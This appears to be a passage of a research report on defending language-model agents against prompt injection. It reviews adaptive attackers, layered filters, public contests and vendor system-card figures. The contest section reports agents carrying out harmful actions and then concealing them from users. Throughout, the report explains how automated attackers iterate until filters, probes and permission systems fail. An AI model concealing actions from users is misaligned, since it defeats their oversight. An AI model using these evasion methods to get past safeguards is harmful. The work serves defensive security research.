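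## Tests in which an automated attacker adapts to the defence

The cascades for student questions, résumés and support chats all faced fixed attacks, which nobody revised after a failure. An automated attacker is a program, usually built around a language model, that submits an attack, checks the result and tries again, sometimes hundreds of times. Defences with attack success rates (ASRs) near zero on fixed attacks have often failed more than 90% of the time against such a program.

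### Twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against ten of the twelve. The team, which includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the work at USENIX Security in 2026.

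Nasr and colleagues used automated attackers that differed in access and feedback. One had full access to a model's weights, and they used it against a single defence. Another saw the defended system's replies and a score for each, and adjusted its own weights to earn higher scores. It had 32 sessions of five attempts per test item. A search attacker saw the agent's output and had up to 800 attempts per scenario. Against filters, it also saw the filter's verdict and confidence score. The team did not limit computing power, because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence at all.

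| Family | Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt sandwiching | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO (against jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Training | StruQ | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Filtering | Prompt Guard 2 | 94% |
| Filtering | ProtectAI | 90% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | 90% |
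| Filtering | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 95% |
| Secret knowledge | DataSentinel | Over 80% |

The rates come from several benchmarks and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences. DataSentinel's figure is the main model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about the same as with no defence.

Prompting defences change only the text around the untrusted input. Spotlighting marks that input, sandwiching repeats the user's request after it, and RPO adds an automatically optimised safety prompt. Spotlighting and sandwiching had attack success rates as low as 1% against the fixed attacks in the agent benchmark AgentDojo. But an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as badly against the search attacker with these defences as without them.

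Meta SecAlign, one of the trained models, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, compared with 96% in these adaptive tests. Nasr and colleagues compare this to image classifiers, for which training on a fixed set of attacks also failed to generalise. Training helped those classifiers when it generated new, optimised attacks at every step. Gong and colleagues found when they designed LocalAlign that this approach would take a great deal of computation for language models.

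The filters were tested on the same Gemini agent. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it and ProtectAI's classifier each reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Many of the successful injections did not look harmful out of context, so a filter could have caught them only by flagging more legitimate text.

Probes can fail in the same way. Alotaibi and Ahmed trained one that separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93. It blocked 89% of plain harmful requests to the Vicuna model, but none of the 100 prompts from an attacker who could test candidate prompts against the probe. On the more cautious Llama 2, it blocked 49% of such prompts.

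The DataSentinel result also matters for chunking, because PromptLocate relies on a modified version of DataSentinel. PromptLocate withstood its designers' own adaptive tests, but Nasr and colleagues did not test it.

People did better than the programs. In a contest with more than 500 participants, at least one person succeeded in each of 29 scenarios, while the search attacker succeeded in 69% of them.

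Nasr and colleagues conclude that tests with fixed attacks are misleading. Public collections of attacks are small, developers use them to design their defences, and real attackers will write something that isn't in them. Surviving an adaptive test also means little unless the tester tried hard to break the defence. They therefore advise designers to spend time attacking their own defences by hand and to release them in a form that others can easily attack. They also warn against treating their automated attacks as a new benchmark to pass.

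The study mainly tests defences one at a time, so it does not establish how well a cascade would perform. Nasr and colleagues write that their attacks still worked when they combined several guardrails, but their results table pairs each model with only one outside defence.

### A filter in front of a trained model

Some of those pairs are nevertheless small cascades. Meta SecAlign 70B is built on Llama 3.3 70B, and Nasr and colleagues put the same filters in front of both models. This comparison is probably the closest published result to an adaptive test of a pre-filter followed by a contrastive adapter. The query counts are medians over the scenarios where the attacker succeeded, and the last column is the share of ordinary tasks the SecAlign agent completed.

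| Filter | ASR, Llama | ASR, SecAlign | Queries, Llama | Queries, SecAlign | Tasks completed, SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96% | 14 | 37 | 73% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 99% | 95% | 22 | 53.5 | 68% |
| ProtectAI | 94% | 94% | 22 | 61 | 34% |
| Model Armor | 82% | 82% | 22 | 70 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 61% | 64% | 45 | 93 | 38% |

The training made almost no difference to whether the attacker eventually succeeded. With 80 scenarios, the small gaps between the two ASR columns could be due to chance. But the attacker needed two to three times as many queries to succeed against SecAlign as against Llama with the same filter.

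PIGuard was the only filter that stopped more than a fifth of the attacks, but it kept the SecAlign agent from completing about half of its ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep even their modest protection if operators adjusted them to an acceptable false-positive rate.

### How much the attacker's skill matters

An adaptive test can miss a defence's weaknesses if its attacker is weak. *PISmith* trains a language model with four billion parameters to attack a defended system by trial and error, using only that system's replies. The attacker trained on 100 examples from one set of questions and then had ten attempts at each case in 13 benchmarks.

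The attacker model succeeded in an average of 87% of single attempts against the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, and at least one of its ten attempts succeeded in almost every case. Fixed attacks had succeeded 4% to 7% of the time. When the same small attacker model was trained with a standard method, using the same data and access, it succeeded in only 5% of attempts. An earlier specialised method reached 48%. A team that had tried only the standard method could have reported an adaptive attack success rate of 5% and concluded that the defence was robust.

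The study also tested seven other defences, including DataFilter, PIGuard, Prompt Guard and DataSentinel, each on its own with a small Qwen model. None resisted the attacker while keeping the model useful. The defences with lower attack success rates tended to block harmless text as well as attacks.

Newer models with built-in protection resisted attacks better at first. On AgentDojo, 24% of single attempts succeeded against GPT-5-nano, compared with 62% against GPT-4o-mini. Training the attacker on a wider range of tasks raised its success rate against GPT-5-nano to 52%, so the lower rate was partly due to the attacker's narrower training.

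### Ten attempts against input and output layers

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested defence layers together. The attacks were jailbreaks typed by the user, so the results are only indirect evidence about prompt injection through emails.

The layered defence puts markers around the user's text, tells the model to treat that text as data and adds a reminder of its safety obligations. The model then rereads its answer in a fresh context and replaces it with a refusal if it judges the answer harmful. The attacker is another small language model. It is given each reply and whether the attempt succeeded, but not which defence is in place. It has up to ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests, while the fixed test allows one prepared prompt per request.

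| Defence | Qwen 2.5 7B, fixed | Qwen, adaptive | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed | Llama, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

When the attacker could adapt, attack success rates (ASRs) rose by 8 to 37 percentage points for the defended models and by 40 points for Qwen with no defence, the largest rise. The layered defence had the lowest ASR throughout, although its lead over the self-reminder on Llama could be due to chance. Spotlighting on Llama was twice as easy to defeat as the self-reminder, a difference that the fixed test had not shown.

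The attacker got past the layered defence on Qwen 45% of the time. If ten attempts each had an independent 9.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 64% of the time. The actual rate is lower, presumably because the model refuses some requests however often the attacker asks.

Being able to keep trying helped the attacker more than seeing the replies did. Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the attack on 100 of the requests without showing the attacker any replies. The attacker still succeeded on 41 of them against the layered defence, compared with 48 when it could read the replies and 11 in the fixed test. Making refusals less informative would therefore have helped little here.

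With the fixed prompts on Qwen, the output check supplied most of the layered defence's advantage over spotlighting. The two input measures together had an ASR of 18.3%, only two points lower than spotlighting alone, and adding the check reduced it to 9.7%. Bayoumi and colleagues' explanation is that both input measures depend on the model following an added instruction, so they fail together, while the check examines the answer without the attacker's text. They did not publish the same breakdown for the adaptive attacks.

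The adaptive attacks on Qwen give only limited evidence that spotlighting and the self-reminder fail on the same requests. The attacker beat the self-reminder on 73% of the requests on which it beat spotlighting, but independent failures would have produced 60%, its success rate against the self-reminder across all requests. The figures imply a correlation of about 0.3 between the two defences' failures.

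An earlier version of the defence applied the input measures only to prompts that a classifier had flagged, so that harmless requests would be spared them. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and those 116 accounted for 73% of all successful attacks, so Bayoumi and colleagues removed it. The problem was that the classifier could switch off the rest of the defence. A pre-filter that can only block text doesn't limit protection in this way, because whatever it misses still has to pass the later layers.

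Without the gate, the refusal rate on 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The output check caused only 16 of the 49 wrongful refusals on Qwen and four of the 64 on Llama. An output check alone might therefore offer a better balance between protection and wrongful refusals than the full defence, but Bayoumi and colleagues did not test one.

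### An output filter for known secrets

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested a stricter output check that doesn't use a model. They put three secrets into the developer's instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro and switched off the model's built-in safety filters. Their output filter blocks any reply that contains stretches of those instructions. Most of the team works at Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

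The attacker was another copy of Gemini, which saw the replies and made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds. Deep and colleagues scored leaks from 0 to 1, giving 0.3 for each secret and less for the assistant's name and phrases from the instructions. The table shows when each defence first allowed a leak scoring at least 0.9.

| Defence | Round of first severe leak |
|---|---|
| Text patterns and a classifier on the input | 39 |
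| Security rules in the instructions | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Instructions ranked by priority | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 |
| All of these together | None in 500 |
| Output filter alone | None in 500 |
| All of these plus the output filter | None in 500 |

The defence most like a pre-filter failed first, even though its classifier was a full-sized language model. The exact order may be partly luck, since the published times come from one long run per defence. After 25 rounds, none of these defences had leaked severely. The one that lasted 277 rounds had a worst score of only 0.05 by then, so a test of that length would have made it look nearly perfect.

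When Deep and colleagues combined every layer except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The highest score was 0.10, too low for any of these leaks to have included a secret. The layers that rely on the model thus appear to have reduced the worst leaks without preventing all leaks, although the input filter was also in place and may explain part of the reduction.

Deep and colleagues detected no leaks in 15,000 attacks with the output filter. (They give that as the total for two configurations, but their six runs of 5,000 attacks imply 15,000 for each.) The filter and the scoring both check only for exact matches, so a reply that reworded or encoded a secret would pass the filter and also count as no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest adding a check for meaning.

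An exact-match filter also requires the defender to list in advance the strings that must not get out. That is possible for a password, but no list could cover the earlier office-move example, where the attacker wants the assistant to recommend a removal firm. Deep and colleagues don't report how often their filter blocked harmless replies.

### Stacks against indirect injection

In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026; not the BrowseSafe++ team) combined 13 defences into 65 stacks of one to four layers and tested them against indirect injection on an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Someone who knew the defences and their order then wrote attacks for three of the stacks, and the team ran 100 attacks against each.

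| Stack | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR, fixed attacks | ASR, tailored attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers, restricted tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Action check, cleaning of tool results | 50% | 0% | 11% |
| Markers, two cleaners, action check | 5% | 0% | 8% |

With no defence, the agent completed 80% of ordinary tasks, and the fixed attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time. The four-layer stack was no safer against tailored attacks than the better two-layer stack, and it was nearly useless for ordinary work.

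All three tailored ASRs are low compared with those of Nasr and colleagues, but the attackers were also weaker. When Chen and colleagues replayed the tailored attacks against the agent with no defence, only 14% to 44% succeeded. They also ran an automated attacker with knowledge of the stack, access to the results of earlier attempts and at most five tries. They tested it on eight to ten tasks per stack, and it broke each stack once. This proves that every stack had a weakness, but there were too few tasks to estimate a success rate.

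Chen and colleagues examined 38 of the four-layer stack's failures on ordinary tasks and attributed 30 to interactions between layers and six to a single defence. In one example from their later tests, the marking step inserted its marker into a file number, so the agent asked for a file that didn't exist. In others, a cleaner deleted the evidence that the action check needed to approve a legitimate step. Preserving the structure and source of the cleaned text raised task completion from 5% to 35%, while the ASR on fixed attacks stayed at zero. A developer who adds a layer that rewrites text therefore has to test what the later layers receive.

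A stack can do well against an attacker who has adapted to only one of its layers. Munirathinam took 20 short inputs designed to evade a detector of abrupt changes in style and ran them through a full set of 34 detectors, which caught all 20. With the main classifier switched off, the rest still caught 14. Munirathinam warns that the stack can still be beaten, since it caught only 22 of 30 reworded injections in long business documents. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* that layered filters which stopped conventional jailbreaks often failed against an attack designed to get past each layer, though they still consider layering valuable.

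### A simple defence and weak benchmarks

Near-perfect scores on fixed attacks may reflect the benchmark more than the defence. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) built two simple "firewalls" from prompted language models. The Sanitizer rewrites each tool result to remove injections before the agent reads it, and the Minimizer removes unnecessary private data from the agent's requests to its tools.

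With GPT-4o as the agent, the Sanitizer reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on AgentDojo from 58% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83% to 74%. It also brought the ASR to zero or nearly zero on two of the three other benchmarks. Because the ASR on AgentDojo was already zero, that benchmark could not show any security benefit from adding the Minimizer, which reduced task completion further, to 58%.

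Bhagwatkar and colleagues then examined the benchmarks and found errors that overstated some results and understated others. Agent Security Bench forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection and counted their use as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, the attack success rate with no defence fell from 74% to 9%. In AgentDojo, some injections overwrote information that the user's task required, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent failed the task even if it ignored the attack. Correcting this and some overly strict scoring raised task completion under attack from 61% to 72%. InjecAgent doesn't measure how well the agent performs in ordinary use, so a defence that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

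They also devised a tougher test with three stages, each applied only where the previous one had failed. It starts with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, continues with less obvious prepared attacks and ends with a language model that knows the defence and has ten rounds of feedback. These are the results for AgentDojo's Slack tasks:

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Added by prepared attacks | Added by adaptive attacker | Total ASR |
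|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8% | 64% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30% |

Most of the failures of PromptArmor, which also relies on a prompted language model, came before the adaptive attacker began. Its good results on older benchmarks evidently depended on those attacks being obvious. The Sanitizer held up better, but it still failed in almost a third of cases after appearing perfect. The attacker also had only ten rounds, which is few compared with the 800 queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed.

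### The value of raising an attacker's costs

Defenders can reply that a defence doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Bayoumi and colleagues designed theirs to make attacks require more resources, not to make them impossible, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues point out that only a much more capable attacker got past the Sanitizer. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. They object only to calling a defence secure when an attacker could break it with, for example, a day on a GPU cluster.

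Whether a higher cost deters anyone depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Roughly, an attack is worth attempting when:

number of targets × chance of success × gain per success > cost of finding the attack

Together, training the model and adding PIGuard raised the median number of queries in Nasr and colleagues' test from 14 to 93. At a hypothetical one cent per query, the attacker would spend 93 cents instead of 14, which would hardly discourage someone hoping to redirect a payment. Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker needed about four minutes per request on a single consumer graphics card.

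The number of attempts an attacker needs matters more when each one is visible or slow. If a stranger has to send a company 93 suspicious emails, its staff have 93 chances to notice. But the attacker may be able to practise in private first, because Prompt Guard, PIGuard and ProtectAI's classifier are publicly available and many commercial assistants let anyone open an account.

Attacks developed against one system may not work as well on another. Bayoumi and colleagues took attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen model and replayed them once against Llama with the same defence, and only 7% succeeded. *PISmith*'s attacker carried over much better, though to new tasks rather than new models. Once its owner has paid for the training, it can produce attacks for new documents that usually work on the first attempt, so the cost per victim becomes very small.

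Choosing a more resistant model can increase the number of attempts an attacker needs by more than adding a filter does. In Deep and colleagues' test with no added defence, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked everything within about 100 attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's worst leak took about 3,000. But each model acted as its own attacker, so Claude may have been a less effective attacker as well as a stronger defender.

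Making attacks harder also led to more wrongful refusals for users. Bayoumi and colleagues calculate that, on Qwen, the self-reminder reduced adaptive ASR by 11.7 points for each percentage point it added to wrongful refusals, while the layered defence reduced it by only 2.9. Moving from spotlighting to the layered defence reduced ASR by just 1.6 points for each added point of refusals. That trade-off may be acceptable for an assistant that can send money, but not for one that only summarises newsletters.

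## Public contests and reports from deployed systems

In Nasr and colleagues' tests, people broke scenarios that the automated attacker could not. Public games and contests collect attacks from people on a much larger scale. The companies that run assistants describe their defences but publish few figures on how those defences affect ordinary users.

### Gandalf's joint score for security and utility

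Gandalf is a web game from the security company Lakera in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. More than a million people have played it since May 2023. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) used a randomised version of the game to compare defences, collecting 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players in just over five weeks.

They score a defence D with a formula that combines its effects on attackers and on legitimate users:

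V(D) = (1 − λ) × Q(D) + λ × R(D)

- V is the value of the defence to the developer.
- Q is security. Pfister and colleagues suggest the attacker failure rate, the share of attackers' sessions that end without a successful attack.
- R is utility. They suggest the session completion rate, the share of legitimate users' sessions in which the defence blocks nothing.
- λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much weight utility gets.

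A session is a series of prompts from one person, who can learn from each reply. An attack counts as successful whether it works on the first attempt or the fiftieth. If every session had only one prompt, Q would be 1 minus the attack success rate (ASR) and R would be 1 minus the false-positive rate (FPR).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient filter has a Q of 0.60 and an R of 0.99, and a strict one has a Q of 0.90 and an R of 0.80. The strict filter scores higher when λ is 0.5 (0.85 to 0.80), and the lenient one scores higher when λ is 0.8 (0.91 to 0.82). Their scores are equal when λ is about 0.61.

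The developer still has to choose λ, and the choice matters a lot. Q is an average over attackers and R over legitimate users, so the score reflects how rare attackers are only if the developer accounts for that in λ. The basic version also treats every successful attack as equally harmful.

### Shorter answers without a refusal

Players first faced a model with no defence, then one with a short instruction to protect the password. The next three levels came in random order. One added a check for particular words, one added a second model that looked for leaks, and one used a much longer security instruction. The final level combined all three defences.

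To measure how the defences affected legitimate users, Pfister and colleagues sent harmless prompts to the open-ended chatbot at every level. They used 1,000 ordinary prompts from a public collection and 60 borderline ones they wrote to trigger the defences. For most defences, the completion rate differed greatly between the two sets. The word check, for example, blocked any message containing "password" or "secret". Few ordinary prompts contain those words, but many requests to an IT help desk do.

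The completion rate reflects only blocked requests, but a security instruction can also change the answers users receive. Pfister and colleagues therefore compared each defended model's answers with those of the undefended model, by length and by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The long instruction made answers considerably shorter and changed their content, even when the model did not refuse. The short instruction had similar but smaller effects.

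These measures are rough, because a shorter answer can be just as good, but they do show a change that a block rate would have missed. Checking whether the model left out anything the user needed requires a test with known content, such as the inserted questions in SecFid.

### Narrow applications, combined checks and session limits

The game also assigned each player at random to one of three applications. The table gives the average number of levels that players solved.

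| Application | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chatbot | 1.95 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| Chatbot for one topic | 1.81 | 1.12 | 1.37 |
| Summariser | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Players made less progress against the narrower applications, which Pfister and colleagues take as encouraging evidence for limiting what an assistant does. But the applications also had different defences. In the chatbot that discussed only wizards, the word check blocked every message that did not contain the word "wizard". Such rules may explain some of the difference in players' progress. Pfister and colleagues tested harmless prompts only on the open-ended chatbot, so it is unknown how narrowing affects ordinary users.

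Combining the defences made the game much harder. Everyone who reached the final level had already beaten each of the three defences separately, but only 2.9% of them beat the combination in the open-ended chatbot. The figure was about 6% in the other two applications, perhaps because their earlier levels had eliminated more of the weaker players.

Pfister and colleagues then sent the last prompt of each session to all three defences. All three blocked only 14.5% of these prompts, so the defences were catching different attacks. Three detectors can produce eight combinations of verdicts, which allows 256 rules for when to block, few enough for a computer to try them all. The rule with the highest V depended on λ and sometimes fell between blocking on any flag and blocking only when all three agree.

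A defence can also use the session's history. Pfister and colleagues found that the combined defence would have stopped 75% of the attackers whose final prompt passed all three checks if it had ended each session after three flags, because most had been flagged while searching for a prompt that worked.

They estimated the effect on ordinary users from artificial sessions of independently chosen prompts. Real users often rephrase a question after a refusal, so their false alarms cluster and the true effect could be quite different. A session limit also works much better against direct injection than indirect, because an attacker who sends an email takes no part in the session, and ending it would cut off the victim.

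### Single and combined defences in LLMail-Inject

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest, whose emails have already served as test data in several places, tested indirect injection. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that 839 people sent 461,640 submissions in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. They competed for cash prizes by attacking four defences, individually and all together.

The share of submissions that succeed depends partly on where teams spend their time, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also calculated a team success rate, the share of teams that solved a challenge among those that attempted it. The first column below gives this rate for a task in which the attacker had to steal a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The second shows how many of 25,323 first-phase attacks each detector caught in a later replay. The third shows false alarms on 1,000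 real workplace emails from the Enron archive.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Attacks caught in replay | Enron emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield, a text classifier | 60% | 60.4% | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – | – |
| TaskTracker, a probe of internal activity | 44% | 76.1% | 4.0% |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 99.4% | 5.0% |
| All combined | 17% | 99.8% | 10.0% |

The judge caught 99.4% of the attacks in the replay, yet almost a third of the teams that tried to beat it succeeded. A team can try many emails and needs only one to work.

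Adding the other detectors to the judge reduced the share of attacks missed from 0.6% to 0.2%. They helped less than their separate scores suggest, because on their own they missed 4.4% of all attacks but roughly a third of those the judge had missed. Compared with the judge alone, the combination roughly halved the team success rate and doubled the false alarms. It flagged 10% of the Enron emails, and would have flagged about 14% if the detectors' false alarms had been independent. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider even 10% too high for a deployed product.

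With spotlighting, almost no attack succeeded when the assistant was Phi-3, a small open-weight model, and had more than two emails to read. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that this was because the model could not make sense of the altered text. If so, the defence also kept the assistant from understanding legitimate emails.

For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and added a blocklist of earlier attacks and their close paraphrases. No team beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences in place. The attacks had also become harder to detect, since an updated Prompt Shield caught 68% of first-phase attacks but only 49% of second-phase attacks. The organisers changed at least six things at once, so it's unclear which of them mattered. The second phase also drew only a quarter as many submissions as the first.

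### The 2026 contest on concealed attacks

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest to attack AI agents. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and two government institutes, and offered $40,000 in prizes. For most attacks, the agent had to carry out a harmful action and then give a final reply that did not reveal it to the user, who might otherwise step in.

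Over three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The concealment rule makes these rates lower than the rates of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the contest's conditions in about half of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5's reply met them in about a quarter of such cases, which implies that it carried out the harmful action in about 2% of attempts.

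The success rate per attempt is also a poor measure of how well a model resists a persistent attacker. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes against every model kept accumulating at a fairly steady pace, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. The rate depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack privately before asking for a verdict, and they asked for one on only a quarter of their attempts. The overall success rate was 3.2% of all attempts, but 12.8% of those submitted for a verdict.

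Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models at rates from 44% to 81%. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore overestimate its security. The most widely effective template, written by a single participant, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

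### What volunteer attackers can show

People choose to enter these contests, and a few skilled participants produce a large share of the successes, so a defence may go unbroken only because nobody able to break it entered.

Model rankings are more reliable than attack success rates, provided each model gets similar attention from attackers. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher attack success rates.

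The rates don't predict how often attacks will succeed in everyday use. Participants in the 2026 contest could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that a stranger sending an email usually lacks. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. That is reasonable given what the contestants knew, but an attacker with more time or more to gain could do better than they did. The contest also tested models without outside filters, so its results don't describe complete products.

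### Detection and limits at Google and Microsoft

In a 2025 account of its defences, Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. The distinction also fits most of the layers Google describes for its assistant Gemini.

| | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting or resisting injections | Classifiers for emails and files, security reminders around the prompt, training on attacks | Prompt Shields, spotlighting, carefully written system prompts |
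| Limiting what an injection can do | No display of external images, removal of suspicious links, confirmation of risky actions | Access controls on files, blocking of known ways to leak data, user approval |

Microsoft writes that it tries to design its products so that a successful injection causes no harm, rather than relying on blocking every injection. Copilot in Outlook, for instance, can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it, so even an attacker with complete control of the draft can't send it.

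Some limits still depend on detection. Google relies on its Safe Browsing service to recognise unsafe links before removing them. Blocking all external images requires no detection, but users lose harmless images too.

Neither company's account includes figures for how many injections its classifiers catch or how much harmless text they flag. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure does not cover prompt injection. Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest provides some of the missing figures, because it used Prompt Shield, a production classifier. Prompt Shield caught 60% of first-phase attacks and flagged none of the 1,000 Enron emails. Microsoft says it updates the classifier continually, so the current version may do better.

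### Attack rates in Anthropic's reports

Developers also publish system cards, which are safety reports on new models. Anthropic's results are unusually detailed, with separate figures for different numbers of attempts and for the model with and without safeguards. In February 2026, VentureBeat's coverage of the Claude Opus 4.6 card presented Anthropic as the only developer to publish such numbers.

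Anthropic tested agents that use a web browser against an adaptive attacker, which made 100 attempts in each test environment. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, so the share of environments that the attacker broke at least once could be much higher.

| Model | No safeguards | Older safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
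| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |

The older safeguards made little difference, while the improved ones stopped about 80% or more of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The choice of model mattered much less with the improved safeguards. Without a false positive rate for ordinary browsing, it is unclear whether the improved safeguards recognise attacks better or just block more text.

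Prompt injections succeed much more often when attackers can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by Gray Swan in which 4.7% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Rates for competitors such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%. If each attempt against Claude had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate after 100 would have been about 99%, so some targets seem to be much harder than others.

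Results also depend on the agent's task. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The safeguards therefore prevented about a quarter of the breaches, a far smaller share than the browser results might suggest.

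Newer models have done much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on a Claude Opus 5 browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. In a general test by Gray Swan with 15 attempts, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

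Anthropic's Boris Cherny, quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, says that the success rate of prompt injection attacks drops to about zero when Anthropic combines the model's own training with injection probes and auto mode. In the quoted passage, he does not say how often these layers interrupt legitimate work. The Opus 5.5 card's summary says that Anthropic is working to reduce the false positive rate of its separate classifiers for cybersecurity misuse, but gives no figure.

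### Fixed permissions and what they cost

If an attacker with enough attempts can get past a detector, the operator needs a defence that still works when the detector fails. One such defence is a fixed permission, a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model. Before the agent sends a message or moves money, the software checks the proposed action against the rule. For example, a mail assistant might have permission to reply only to people already in the thread. An injection could cause the model to write to someone else, but the software would block the message.

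Some designs also track where information came from. They follow a rule used in computer security since the 1970s that a program that has read untrusted data may not change anything important. Applied strictly, the rule would stop an assistant that has read a stranger's email from sending email until the user approves.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* tested one such system, Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permissions. The team works at LaunchSafe, which develops agent-security tools. The tests used a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, on eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo applications. The results are averages over three runs, all with the agent under attack.

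| Application | ASR without Progent | ASR with Progent | Tasks completed without Progent | Tasks completed with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

In banking, Progent's permissions stopped most attacks without reducing the number of tasks the agent completed. In the workspace application, no attack had succeeded even without Progent, yet the agent completed only half as many tasks with it. It also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

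These drawbacks are partly specific to Progent, in which a language model writes the permissions for each task and can extend them as the task proceeds. This test used the same small Qwen model for that job, whereas Progent's designers had used GPT-4o. CaMeL, which tracks the source of each piece of data, reduced task completion much less. According to its designers' figures, which the LaunchSafe study cites, it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with a stronger model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It used almost three times as many tokens.

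The LaunchSafe team also wrote an adaptive attack to trick the model that writes Progent's permissions. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack. The team suggests that disguising the request made the agent itself less likely to obey it. Because the test used one attack template and a weak agent, it is only slight evidence that permissions hold up against a determined attacker.

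Permissions are hardest to set when the user wants the assistant to act on someone else's text, for example by adding any meeting requested in an email to the user's calendar. Designers usually ask the user to approve each action, because forbidding such actions would make the assistant useless for the task and always allowing them would help an attacker. Users who get too many of these requests tend to approve them without reading, which the study calls approval fatigue.

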